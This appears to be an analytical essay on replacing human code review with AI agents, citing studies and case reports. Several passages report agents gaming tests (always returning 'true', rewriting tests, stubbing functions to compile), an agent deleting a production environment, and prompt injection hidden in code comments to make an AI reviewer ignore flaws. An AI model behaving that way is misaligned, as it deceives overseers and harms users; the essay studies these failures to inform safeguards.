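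In *High Agreement, Shallow Reasoning*, Amorim, Fortunato and colleagues (2026) report much closer agreement on taste. They showed two models 146 pairs of Java code, each with a version from before and after someone had tidied it, and asked which version was better. ChatGPT 5-mini agreed with human reviewers on 91.8% of the pairs and Llama 4 Scout on 82.9%. But people had approved the tidied version in every pair, and the prompt always showed it second. A program that always chose the second version would have scored 100%, so the experiment can't show whether the models can tell a good change from a bad one.

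The two models also agreed with each other less than the paper reports. It gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, but the published counts give about 0.1, barely better than chance.

### What reviewers contribute besides finding bugs

In *There is more to code review than (automatable) detection*, Allspaw (2026) accuses Monperrus of falling for the "substitution myth", in which someone divides a person's work into functions, shows that a machine can perform each one, and declares the person redundant. Allspaw thinks this leaves out the most valuable part of the work, which is combining the functions and adapting to circumstances that nobody planned for. Like Monperrus, Allspaw offers arguments and examples rather than measurements.

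Allspaw considers it a finding when an experienced engineer reads a change and says "I don't understand this", because the confusion suggests that the code is too complex or its purpose unclear. A language model can process any code, so it doesn't give this warning. Kazemi (2024) likewise found that automatic reviewers couldn't fully replace people in asking questions, although the models tested are long outdated.

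Monperrus could reply that human confusion matters only if people will have to work on the code. If agents do all the maintenance, a team should check whether agents misread the code, for example by having several of them explain it separately and comparing the answers. This check might also predict human confusion, since Rong and colleagues found that larger models and professional developers tend to understand the same pieces of code. But most teams still expect people to step in when something goes badly wrong, and Allspaw's objection is strong for them because an outage is too late to discover that nobody understands the program.

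Reviewers also ask whether a change should be made at all. One of Allspaw's examples is "This solves the symptom, not the problem". Responding to a similar objection, Monperrus argues that teams should settle architecture in design documents and dedicated reviews, because reviewers of individual changes mostly comment on surface defects and style. That works for planned features but less well for decisions that come up while someone is writing the code, such as the choice to alter the online shop's shared function instead of sorting the list on the customer page. An AI reviewer could question that choice too, but in Zhang's experiment the tools commented on design much less often than people did.

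Allspaw adds that people notice what is missing from a change, and cites AbsenceBench as evidence that models don't, although its results are of little use for judging current agents.

The objection about knowledge outside the repository is harder to answer. A reviewer may know that the service failed last Tuesday, that another team is about to retire the interface the change relies on, or that the legal department has forbidden logging a certain field. A team could write such things down or give its agents access to messages and incident reports. Monperrus also makes an exception for changes that depend on requirements no agent has been given. But an agent without information about the legal department's decision has no reason to treat a change to the logs as one of these exceptions.

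A human reviewer helps only if they happen to know the relevant fact. In the security experiment, the only uninstructed reviewer who caught the sensitive data in the logs had received emails about the problem at work. The experiment supports Allspaw's claim that outside knowledge matters, but also suggests that assigning any available colleague is an unreliable way to bring that knowledge to a review.

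Allspaw also argues that people review more carefully when they know they are personally responsible for approving a change, whereas an agent suffers no consequences. This is plausible, but responsibility doesn't guarantee attention. McIntosh and colleagues found many changes in large projects that only the author had approved or that teammates had approved without comment. A person can also be responsible for a change without reading it by deciding which checks it must pass, as a manager is responsible for a team's work. An experiment could test whether responsibility leads reviewers to find more bugs, but neither Allspaw nor Monperrus cites one.

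Monperrus partly concedes that agents can't replace review as a way of passing on knowledge. Agents can write explanations for every change, but Allspaw replies that a review conversation changes how both people think about the program, which reading a summary doesn't. *The End of Code Review* recommends pair programming (two people writing code together) and mentoring to replace the informal conversations that teams would lose. This is sensible, but it means that agents alone would not be enough to pass on knowledge, and that some of the time saved on review would go to pair programming and mentoring.

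### Changes that pass their tests but are not acceptable

If passing tests were enough to make a change acceptable, an agent reviewer would have little left to judge. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examined how often passing tests is enough. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of three Python projects review 296 changes written by AI models, along with 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

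The maintainers accepted only 68% of the changes written by people. To adjust for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions, METR divided models' acceptance rates by this figure, so a 34% acceptance rate became a score of 50%. After this adjustment, models' scores averaged 24 percentage points below their test scores, compared with 35 points before it, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

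Some of the rejected changes only had poor style, but others broke other code or didn't solve the reported problem, even though they passed the tests. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' automatic checks, and the models got only one attempt, whereas a human author would normally revise a change after comments. METR doesn't conclude that models can't write acceptable changes. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which improved on its predecessor mainly in code quality, so the gap may have shrunk since.

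This experiment is good evidence that someone or something has to judge a change after it passes its tests. It doesn't show that the judge has to be a person, because METR didn't have AI reviewers judge the same changes. The maintainers also rejected nearly a third of the changes that their own projects had merged, which makes a human verdict look less like a fixed standard. A model that disagreed with a maintainer on a third of all changes might do no worse than another maintainer.

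FrontierCode, a benchmark from June 2026, turns maintainers' standards into criteria that can be applied repeatedly. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes its aim as measuring whether a maintainer would merge a change. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the benchmark grades each change using hidden tests and a list of criteria written by maintainers, which cover correct behaviour, regressions, style and the project's conventions. Cognition, the company behind FrontierCode, sells a coding agent.

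FrontierCode gives Monperrus some support, because it shows that maintainers can write down much of what they look for. People could then spend their time writing criteria instead of reading every change. But the criteria can include only what maintainers thought of in advance, and Allspaw's examples are mostly things nobody thinks of until they see the change.

### When the same model writes and reviews

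Monperrus acknowledges that a model may overlook the kinds of mistakes it tends to make. Suppose the support team asked for the "largest orders", meaning the largest unpaid balances, and an agent sorted by purchase amount. A reviewing model from the same family, trained in much the same way, would probably misread the request too and approve the change. Its review would add little, as would tests based on the same misunderstanding.

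A reviewing model from another company might interpret the request differently from the model that wrote the code, but it could have more trouble following that code. Gao and colleagues found that models predict the output of their own programs better than the output of programs written by other models. A reviewer from the same model family may therefore trace what the code does more accurately but be worse at questioning its assumptions.

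Monperrus suggests having several agents, possibly using different models, review each change to reduce shared mistakes. Yang and colleagues tested a version of this with GPT-5.6 Sol. In two of the setups, one agent combined three reviews into a single list. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote all three reviews in one setup, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote one each in the other. The figures below are averages over both kinds of bug.

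| Setup | Known bug was the first finding | Known bug was among the first five | Cost per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 37% | 57% | $1.80 |
| Three reviews by the same model | 37% | 61% | $6.30 |
| Three reviews by different models | 39% | 60% | $6.20 |
| One review with instructions to be comprehensive | 38% | 63% | $1.60 |

Mixing models did slightly better than repeating one model on the first finding and slightly worse on the first five, so it had no clear advantage. Asking a single model to be more thorough found more bugs in its first five findings than either combination, at about a quarter of the cost. But Yang and colleagues didn't test a model on changes written by its own family, which is where mixing should help most, so mixing may still be worth doing for agent-written code.

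Different models can also make the same mistake. In a task from Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model accepted a faulty condition because a comment in the code and the description of the change both stated what the condition was supposed to do. In a task from the search engine Elasticsearch, Opus 5 assumed the faulty line was correct and checked the rest of the file against it. An agent that writes a change usually writes the comments and description too, so its misunderstanding could mislead a reviewing model from any company. A team could reduce this risk by having the reviewer work out what the code does before it sees the author's explanation.

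Monperrus would require the reviewing agents to agree before a change is approved. If the agents make independent mistakes, this catches more wrong changes but also blocks more correct ones. For example, if three independent reviewers each reject 7% of correct changes, as Opus 4.5 did with equivalent pairs in Ugare and Chandra's experiment, all three would accept about 80% of correct changes (0.93³), and the team would have to recheck the other 20%. If the reviewers make the same mistakes, they block fewer correct changes, but the extra reviewers catch few additional wrong ones.

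An attacker could also deceive an agent reviewer with instructions, hidden in a comment or other text in the code, to ignore a security flaw. Monperrus calls this a new kind of attack that human reviewers don't face, and says that no defence fully solves it. Using several models would help only if the same instructions didn't work on all of them. A project that accepts changes from strangers therefore has more reason to keep human review than a company whose own agents write all its code.

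### Choosing the changes that people read

Monperrus's proposal depends on correctly separating changes that need a person's review from those that don't. Some are easy to classify, such as a new payment system or a change to regulated medical software. But the shop's edit to its sort function was one line long and had no obvious connection to refunds, and Cloudflare's change was a small attempt to save memory. Both would probably have counted as routine. Someone would have had to know what else these changes affected to recognise them as risky, and an agent that knew this would probably have found the bug anyway.

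Using an agent's uncertainty to decide which changes people should review has the same limitation. The agent can flag a change it finds hard to judge, but it won't flag one it has confidently misunderstood.

Some features of a change can help a team decide whether a person should review it. In Yang's experiment, agents were less likely to find bugs in large changes, in changes that mixed several kinds of files, and in bug fixes. They were also less likely to find bugs that weren't visible in the diff, but a team can't sort changes this way because it doesn't know where the bugs are. Compared with the agents, human reviewers did relatively well on maintainability problems and relatively badly on severe bugs. This suggests that people should concentrate on whether the team can maintain a change in the long run, rather than reread every line for crashes.

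Yang and colleagues conclude that agents can work without human review only on narrow changes with minor consequences. Even Opus 5 missed more than a quarter of the known bugs, although agents were better at finding severe bugs than minor ones. But people miss bugs too, so a team should compare the bugs that get through with and without human review, and weigh the difference against the time reviewers spend. Amorim and colleagues cite an estimate that developers spend more than six hours a week on review, about 15% of a 40-hour week.

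A team can estimate what it would lose by dropping human review if it has people check a random sample of the changes its agents have approved. If they read 200 changes and find no serious fault, the rate of serious faults is probably below 1.5%, provided the reviewers would have recognised one. Since reviewers often miss bugs, they should also run the code, and the team should track faults that appear later. Random sampling can reveal mistakes that the agents made confidently, which people would miss if they reviewed only the changes the agents were unsure about.

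## How far software can be developed without people reading the changes

Teams already develop some software without a person reading every change. This works best when the team can catch mistakes in other ways, such as comparing the program with an old version or running a very large set of tests, and can quickly undo a change. Most ordinary work has only weaker versions of these safeguards. For now, it is more realistic for people to read only the changes in which a mistake would do serious harm.

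### Why checking limits the speed

Suppose a team spends 60 of every 100 working hours writing code changes and 40 checking them. If agents wrote the changes instantly, checking them would still take 40 hours, so the team could deliver at most 2.5 times as many changes in the same time (100 ÷ 40). If agents made writing ten times faster, writing would take 6 hours and the team would deliver about 2.2 times as many (100 ÷ 46).

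This is an example of Amdahl's law, which engineers first used to calculate how much faster a computer runs when only part of its work speeds up. If checking takes a share *c* of the original time and writing becomes *s* times faster, the overall speed-up is 1 ÷ (*c* + (1 − *c*)/*s*). However large *s* becomes, the overall speed-up can't exceed 1 ÷ *c*.

Agents may also change how long checking takes. The table is based on the assumptions that writing code takes no time and that checking it used to take 40 of every 100 hours.

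| Time to check each change | Hours for the same number of changes | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Half as long as before | 20 | 5 times |
| The same | 40 | 2.5 times |
| 1.5 times as long | 60 | 1.7 times |
| 2.5 times as long | 100 | None |

The 40% is only an assumption. The estimate that developers spend about 15% of their week on review would put the limit at 6.7 times, but it leaves out the time they spend writing tests, investigating failures and trying out the program.

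Many engineers think code review now slows them down. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers. Half said each developer was opening at least 25% more pull requests since adopting AI tools, and 67% said pull requests had grown larger. Review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in software delivery for 45%, and more respondents said review had slowed down (38%) than sped up (25%).

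These are opinions, and the survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review, so it benefits if managers believe human review is a bottleneck. The answers still give some idea of how people review code in practice. Although 82% said developers manually review most or all AI-written code, 58% said they understand the intent of a change but not every detail. Another 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. Removing human readers would therefore often remove only a quick look at the code.

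Maintenance work, like checking, grows with output. Willison (2026) quotes the programmer James Shore, who points out that a team that doubles its output without making code easier to maintain will also double its maintenance work. The gain in speed then lasts only until maintenance takes up the time the team saved.

### A chip maker that relied on tests

The chip maker Centaur designed processors that could run the same software as Intel's, and its engineers didn't review one another's code by default. Designers asked for a review only when they thought something was particularly tricky. Dan Luu, who worked there until 2013, describes its methods in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*. About 1,000 machines constantly generated and ran tests for roughly 20 designers and 20 test engineers. A fifth of the machines reran old tests, while the rest generated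 new ones by fuzzing. One or two engineers sorted the failures into real faults and false alarms.

Luu, a former Centaur employee, recalls that the company shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year, and guesses that typical software companies ship perhaps a thousand times as many per person. Neither figure comes from published counts. Even so, Centaur is a strong counterexample to the view that a complicated product needs routine review to be reliable.

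Luu estimates that testing still took 55% of Centaur's total effort, since half of its engineers were testers and everyone spent about a tenth of their time only looking for bugs. By Amdahl's law, the company would have been at most 1.8 times as fast even if design work had taken no time. Machines ran the tests, but people had to build the test generators and interpret the failures.

Processors also suit this method unusually well. Intel's manuals and existing chips define in detail what each instruction should do, so a generated test can have a known right answer. That is harder for an online shop. Luu doesn't think this matters much, and reports using the approach successfully on every kind of software that people said it wouldn't work for. But Luu also found that agents were poor at designing such tests in June 2026, so a team that copied Centaur would probably still need people who are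 good at testing.

### A company that bans human review

A team at StrongDM, which sells software for controlling access to company systems, does not allow people to write or review code. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) explains how the team checks its agents' work instead. Early on, agents passed narrow tests by taking shortcuts, such as writing a function that always returned "true". Agents could also rewrite a test stored with the code to match whatever the code did.

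The team responded by writing scenarios, which describe what a user wants to accomplish from start to finish, and often storing them outside the project. A language model can judge whether each run through a scenario meets the user's needs. The team then estimates "satisfaction", the share of all runs that would probably satisfy the user. To run thousands of scenarios an hour, it uses working copies of six outside services, including Slack and Google Docs.

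Keeping the scenarios away from the agents that write the code makes cheating harder, but it doesn't prevent shared mistakes. If the copy of Slack and the program that uses it share a misunderstanding of how Slack behaves, the program could pass every scenario and still fail with the real Slack. Cloudflare's testing environment had a similar gap, because it didn't include the network switches that later failed.

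McCarthy gives no figures for defects, so we know that a company can work this way but not how reliable its software is. He also says that since late 2024, models working on long tasks have tended to build on correct work rather than on errors. But in the experiments on repeated changes, which used much newer models, agents seldom repaired their earlier failures when they couldn't see the tests. StrongDM's scenarios may help its agents do better, though McCarthy reports no comparison.

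The checking is also expensive. McCarthy suggests that a team should spend at least $1,000 per engineer per day on AI models, or about $250,000 per engineer over a year of 250 working days.

It is also unclear who is responsible when this software fails. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* points out that nobody at StrongDM read the code, wrote the tests or built the copies of outside services, while existing legal frameworks are based on the assumption that somebody looked at the work. Kerner reports that engineers disagree about who is accountable when one agent writes a change, another reviews it and an automatic system merges it, with 48% naming the person who requested the change and 14% the person who approved it.

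### Rewrites with an original to match

In May 2026, AI agents translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig into Rust, which automatically prevents many memory errors. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that up to 64 copies of Claude working at once translated 535,496 lines in 11 days for about $165,000. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude.

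The change added about a million lines. At an optimistic 500 lines an hour, one person would have needed about 2,000 hours to read them, roughly a working year. Sumner read many of the lines, comparing the old and new versions side by side, but relied mainly on tests and AI reviewers.

Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, so they could check the Zig and Rust versions in the same way. On Linux, 60,624 tests made almost 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the new version only after the whole suite passed on every platform, and he made sure that the tests had really run. This precaution was sensible because agents had at one point got the code to compile by replacing difficult functions with placeholders.

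At least two other copies of Claude reviewed each piece of work. They saw only the diff, not the author's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. They caught several serious memory errors in code that compiled and looked plausible.

The tests and reviewers still missed 19 known regressions, all of which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Bun's Zig code put a necessary step inside a check called `assert`, which always runs its contents. The translation used Rust's `debug_assert!`, whose contents don't run in released versions. As a result, a feature that updates web pages during development sometimes failed in released versions but worked in debug versions. A person comparing the two lines could easily have missed the difference too.

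Nineteen regressions is a small number for a program of this size, and the new version also fixed 128 bugs from the last Zig version. But Sumner counted the regressions less than two months after the merge, when the new version was available for early testing and Anthropic had used it in its own coding agent for about three weeks. Other faults may have appeared since.

GitHub spent longer on a similar project and released the new code gradually. Agents moved the software that runs its Copilot coding agent from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14.5 weeks. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, says a rewrite of this size was impractical before agents. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports 128 pull requests, which works out to more than 6,000 lines each on average. Toub led the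 work and teammates reviewed it, but no person read all the new code, according to Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*.

*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the team replaced one component at a time and shipped 135 releases along the way. Releasing in small steps makes faults easier to trace because only a few things have changed since the last release, but it doesn't prevent them.

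People read some of the changes in both projects, but the projects show that one engineer with some help can replace hundreds of thousands of lines of code in weeks without anyone reading all of them. Anthropic reports that its developers migrated ten packages of code in one month, so Bun was not an isolated case.

### What ordinary changes lack

When a team translates a program into another language, the old version gives the right answer for almost any input. If the shop translated its order function, it could run both versions on a million real customers and investigate every difference. Engineer's Codex argues that this makes rewrites well suited to agents, although they tend to miss the old system's hidden behaviour. New software has no such reference, and people often discover what they want only by trying it.

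Most changes are somewhere in between. When the shop starts sorting orders by amount, only the customer page should behave differently, so the old program is still a useful reference for everything else. If the team had run last month's refund requests through both the old and new versions, it would have noticed that some refunds had changed. But a large change could produce thousands of differences, and someone has to decide which ones the request justifies.

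Developers who work without an old version can check the program by using it. Martin (2026), in *Human PR Review Is Next*, writes the requirements, has agents build and test the program, and then tries it out without reading the code. For a live football score service, one check is whether the scores match the actual games. Martin admits this leads to a little more downtime. Bronsdon (2026), in *My Robot Army*, has also stopped reading code, except for critical infrastructure and systems that lives depend on. Neither gives a defect rate, so their experience is better evidence that people find this way of working acceptable than that it is reliable.

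It also helps if mistakes are easy to undo. Sumner could merge Bun's new version before he was confident enough to release it, and its early users could return to the old one. Centaur couldn't easily recall a chip once customers had it, so it had to find almost every serious fault beforehand. Centaur's record suggests that a team can work without routine review even when mistakes are hard to undo, but only if it tests far more than most software teams do.

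### Why SQLite refuses agents' code

SQLite, a small database built into most phones and web browsers, is known for its thorough tests, but it doesn't accept code written by agents. Willison quotes the rule as it stood in May 2026, just after the project strengthened it by removing the word "currently". SQLite accepts agents' bug reports if they include a test that reproduces the problem. People may also submit a possible fix as an illustration, but SQLite's own developers write the final version.

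This distinction makes sense because a developer can run a test to see whether a bug is real, but accepting a fix means judging code that the project may have to maintain for decades. Agents have sent SQLite so many bug reports, of varying quality, that the project's developers created a separate forum for them. The lead developer has been fixing problems reported there, so agents can find real faults even in a very well-tested program.

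The rule is weak evidence that agents write worse code than people. SQLite already refused most outside contributions because it requires legal paperwork placing them in the public domain, and the passage Willison quotes gives no reason for excluding agents. But the rule does show that a project's developers may still want to write and understand every change themselves, even when its tests are excellent. SQLite's developers also have a practical reason to be cautious, since copies of a faulty release can remain on people's devices for years.

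### Failures in production

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had been involved in a 13-hour interruption to one of the company's cloud services in December 2025. Engineers had let the agent make changes, and it chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed user error, saying an engineer had broader access than expected and the same thing could have happened with any developer tool. It said it had since required peer review for access to production systems.

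Both accounts can be true, because an agent can make a bad decision and a company can be wrong to let it act on that decision. But the incident is weak evidence about whether people need to read code changes, because the main problem was an action on a running system. A person could have stopped that action by refusing permission, without reading any code.

Individual incidents also can't show whether AI-written changes fail more often than human ones. To find out, companies would need to count how many changes of each kind they released and how many of those caused failures, then compare changes of similar difficulty. Few seem able to do this. In the LeadDev survey, only 22% of respondents said their organisation tracks defects that reach production, and 24% said their organisation tracks no review measures.

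### Choosing what people read with a risk score

Monperrus's proposal to have people read only high-risk changes requires a way to identify them. In the LeadDev survey, 68% said that reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer attention. One way to identify high-risk changes is a predicted-risk score, which estimates the probability that a change will cause a failure. To build one, a company labels its past changes by whether they caused an incident, then trains a model to recognise the harmful ones from features such as their size, the files changed and the text of the code. Meta's Diff Risk Score uses a language model to predict whether a change will cause a production incident. Meta has used it to let low-risk changes through during periods when it would otherwise have blocked almost all changes.

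The company then has to choose the score above which a person reads the change. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 changes would cause an incident, each review takes half an hour, and reviewers catch half of the harmful changes they read. The following numbers are invented, but a useful score would produce a similar pattern.

| Changes that people read | Harmful changes among them | Incidents prevented | Reading time | Extra hours for each additional incident prevented |
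|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 4 | 2 | 25 hours | 12.5 |
| Riskiest 20% | 7 | 3.5 | 100 hours | 50 |
| All | 10 | 5 | 500 hours | 267 |

If an incident loses the company the equivalent of 100 hours of work, the company should read the riskiest 20% of changes but not the rest. More generally, a change is worth reading when *p* × *q* × *L* is greater than *r*, where *p* is the probability that the change is harmful, *q* is the chance that the reviewer catches the problem, *L* is the loss from an incident in hours and *r* is the number of hours the review takes. In this example, the threshold is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 × 100), or a 1% risk of an incident.

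The threshold for sending a change to a human reviewer should be lower where an incident would do more damage. CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that changes to payments, access rights, database structure and interfaces shared between programs should go to an engineer who owns that area. Most of CodeRabbit's own low-risk changes ship without human review. The company also tracks the defects each engineer introduces, and sends changes to a human reviewer if their author has been shipping risky ones without asking for review.

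A risk score can be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. The shop's one-line sorting change, for example, would probably score low. Review can also distort the data the model learns from. If reviewers reliably catch faults in payment code, those faults never cause incidents, and a model trained only on incidents may rate payment changes as safe. The company can reduce this problem by also labelling changes as harmful when reviewers find serious faults in them. It should also retrain the model on agents' changes, because signs of risk in human work, such as an author's inexperience, may not apply to them.

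### Releasing to a few users first

A staged release limits the damage from faults that nobody predicted. A company gives the new version to perhaps 1% of its users and watches for problems before gradually extending it to everyone else. A fault detected in the first stage affects only those users. With automatic rollback, software compares the new version's results with the old one's and restores the old version if, for example, errors rise above a set limit.

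The first group also reveals fewer faults because it is small. Suppose a change breaks one refund in 500, and the first 1% of customers request 100 refunds a day. The chance that at least one refund goes wrong on the first day is only 18% (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰). With 10% of customers and 1,000 refunds, the chance is 86%. A company therefore has to balance the harm from exposing more people against the risk of extending the release before it has processed enough refunds to reveal a fault.

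Releasing a change gradually loses most of its benefit if the rollout is too fast. A change that reordered Cloudflare's replies had already reached most of its servers when the company declared an incident. A slower release would have affected fewer people if Cloudflare had noticed the first failures.

Automatic rollback also depends on measuring the right thing. In March 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code to clear the model's older reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Willison describes a bug that also cleared it on every later turn, which made the agent seem forgetful and repetitive. A system that watched only for crashes would probably have missed the problem, whether a person or an agent had written the change. The shop's misdirected refunds wouldn't cause a crash either, but they would raise the average refund, so a limit on that average might catch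 them.

Users' complaints can reveal some of the remaining faults. Luu built a process in which agents turn support tickets into proposed fixes and try to add tests to catch the same fault in future. People still review the fixes and have so far found no false alarms. But users complain only after a problem has affected them, so this process is suitable only when the harm is small or reversible.

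### Two changes with the same risk

Suppose the shop is considering two small changes. One sorts orders by amount on the customer page only. The other saves storage space by removing the time of day from every order's recorded date. Each has a 2% chance of containing a serious fault. Reviewing either change would take a person half an hour, and they would have a 50% chance of finding the fault if there was one.

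If the first change is wrong, customers see their orders in the wrong sequence until someone restores the old version. If fixing this takes two hours of work, a review saves 0.02 hours on average (0.02 × 0.5 × 2), far less than the half hour the review takes. The shop can reasonably rely on tests and a staged release for this change.

If the second change is wrong, restoring the old code won't bring back the deleted times. The shop may no longer know which of two orders on the same day came last, so the refund feature could select the wrong one. If repairing the records and compensating customers would take 2,000 hours, the same half-hour review saves 20 hours on average. A staged release would help less here, because the first customers affected would still lose their data permanently.

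The shop could also make the second change easier to undo by storing the shortened dates separately and keeping the originals for three months. If a fault then took only 20 hours to fix, a review would save an average of 0.2 hours, less than the half hour it takes. This works only if someone notices the problem before the shop deletes the originals. Deleting them would be a separate change, which a person should check.
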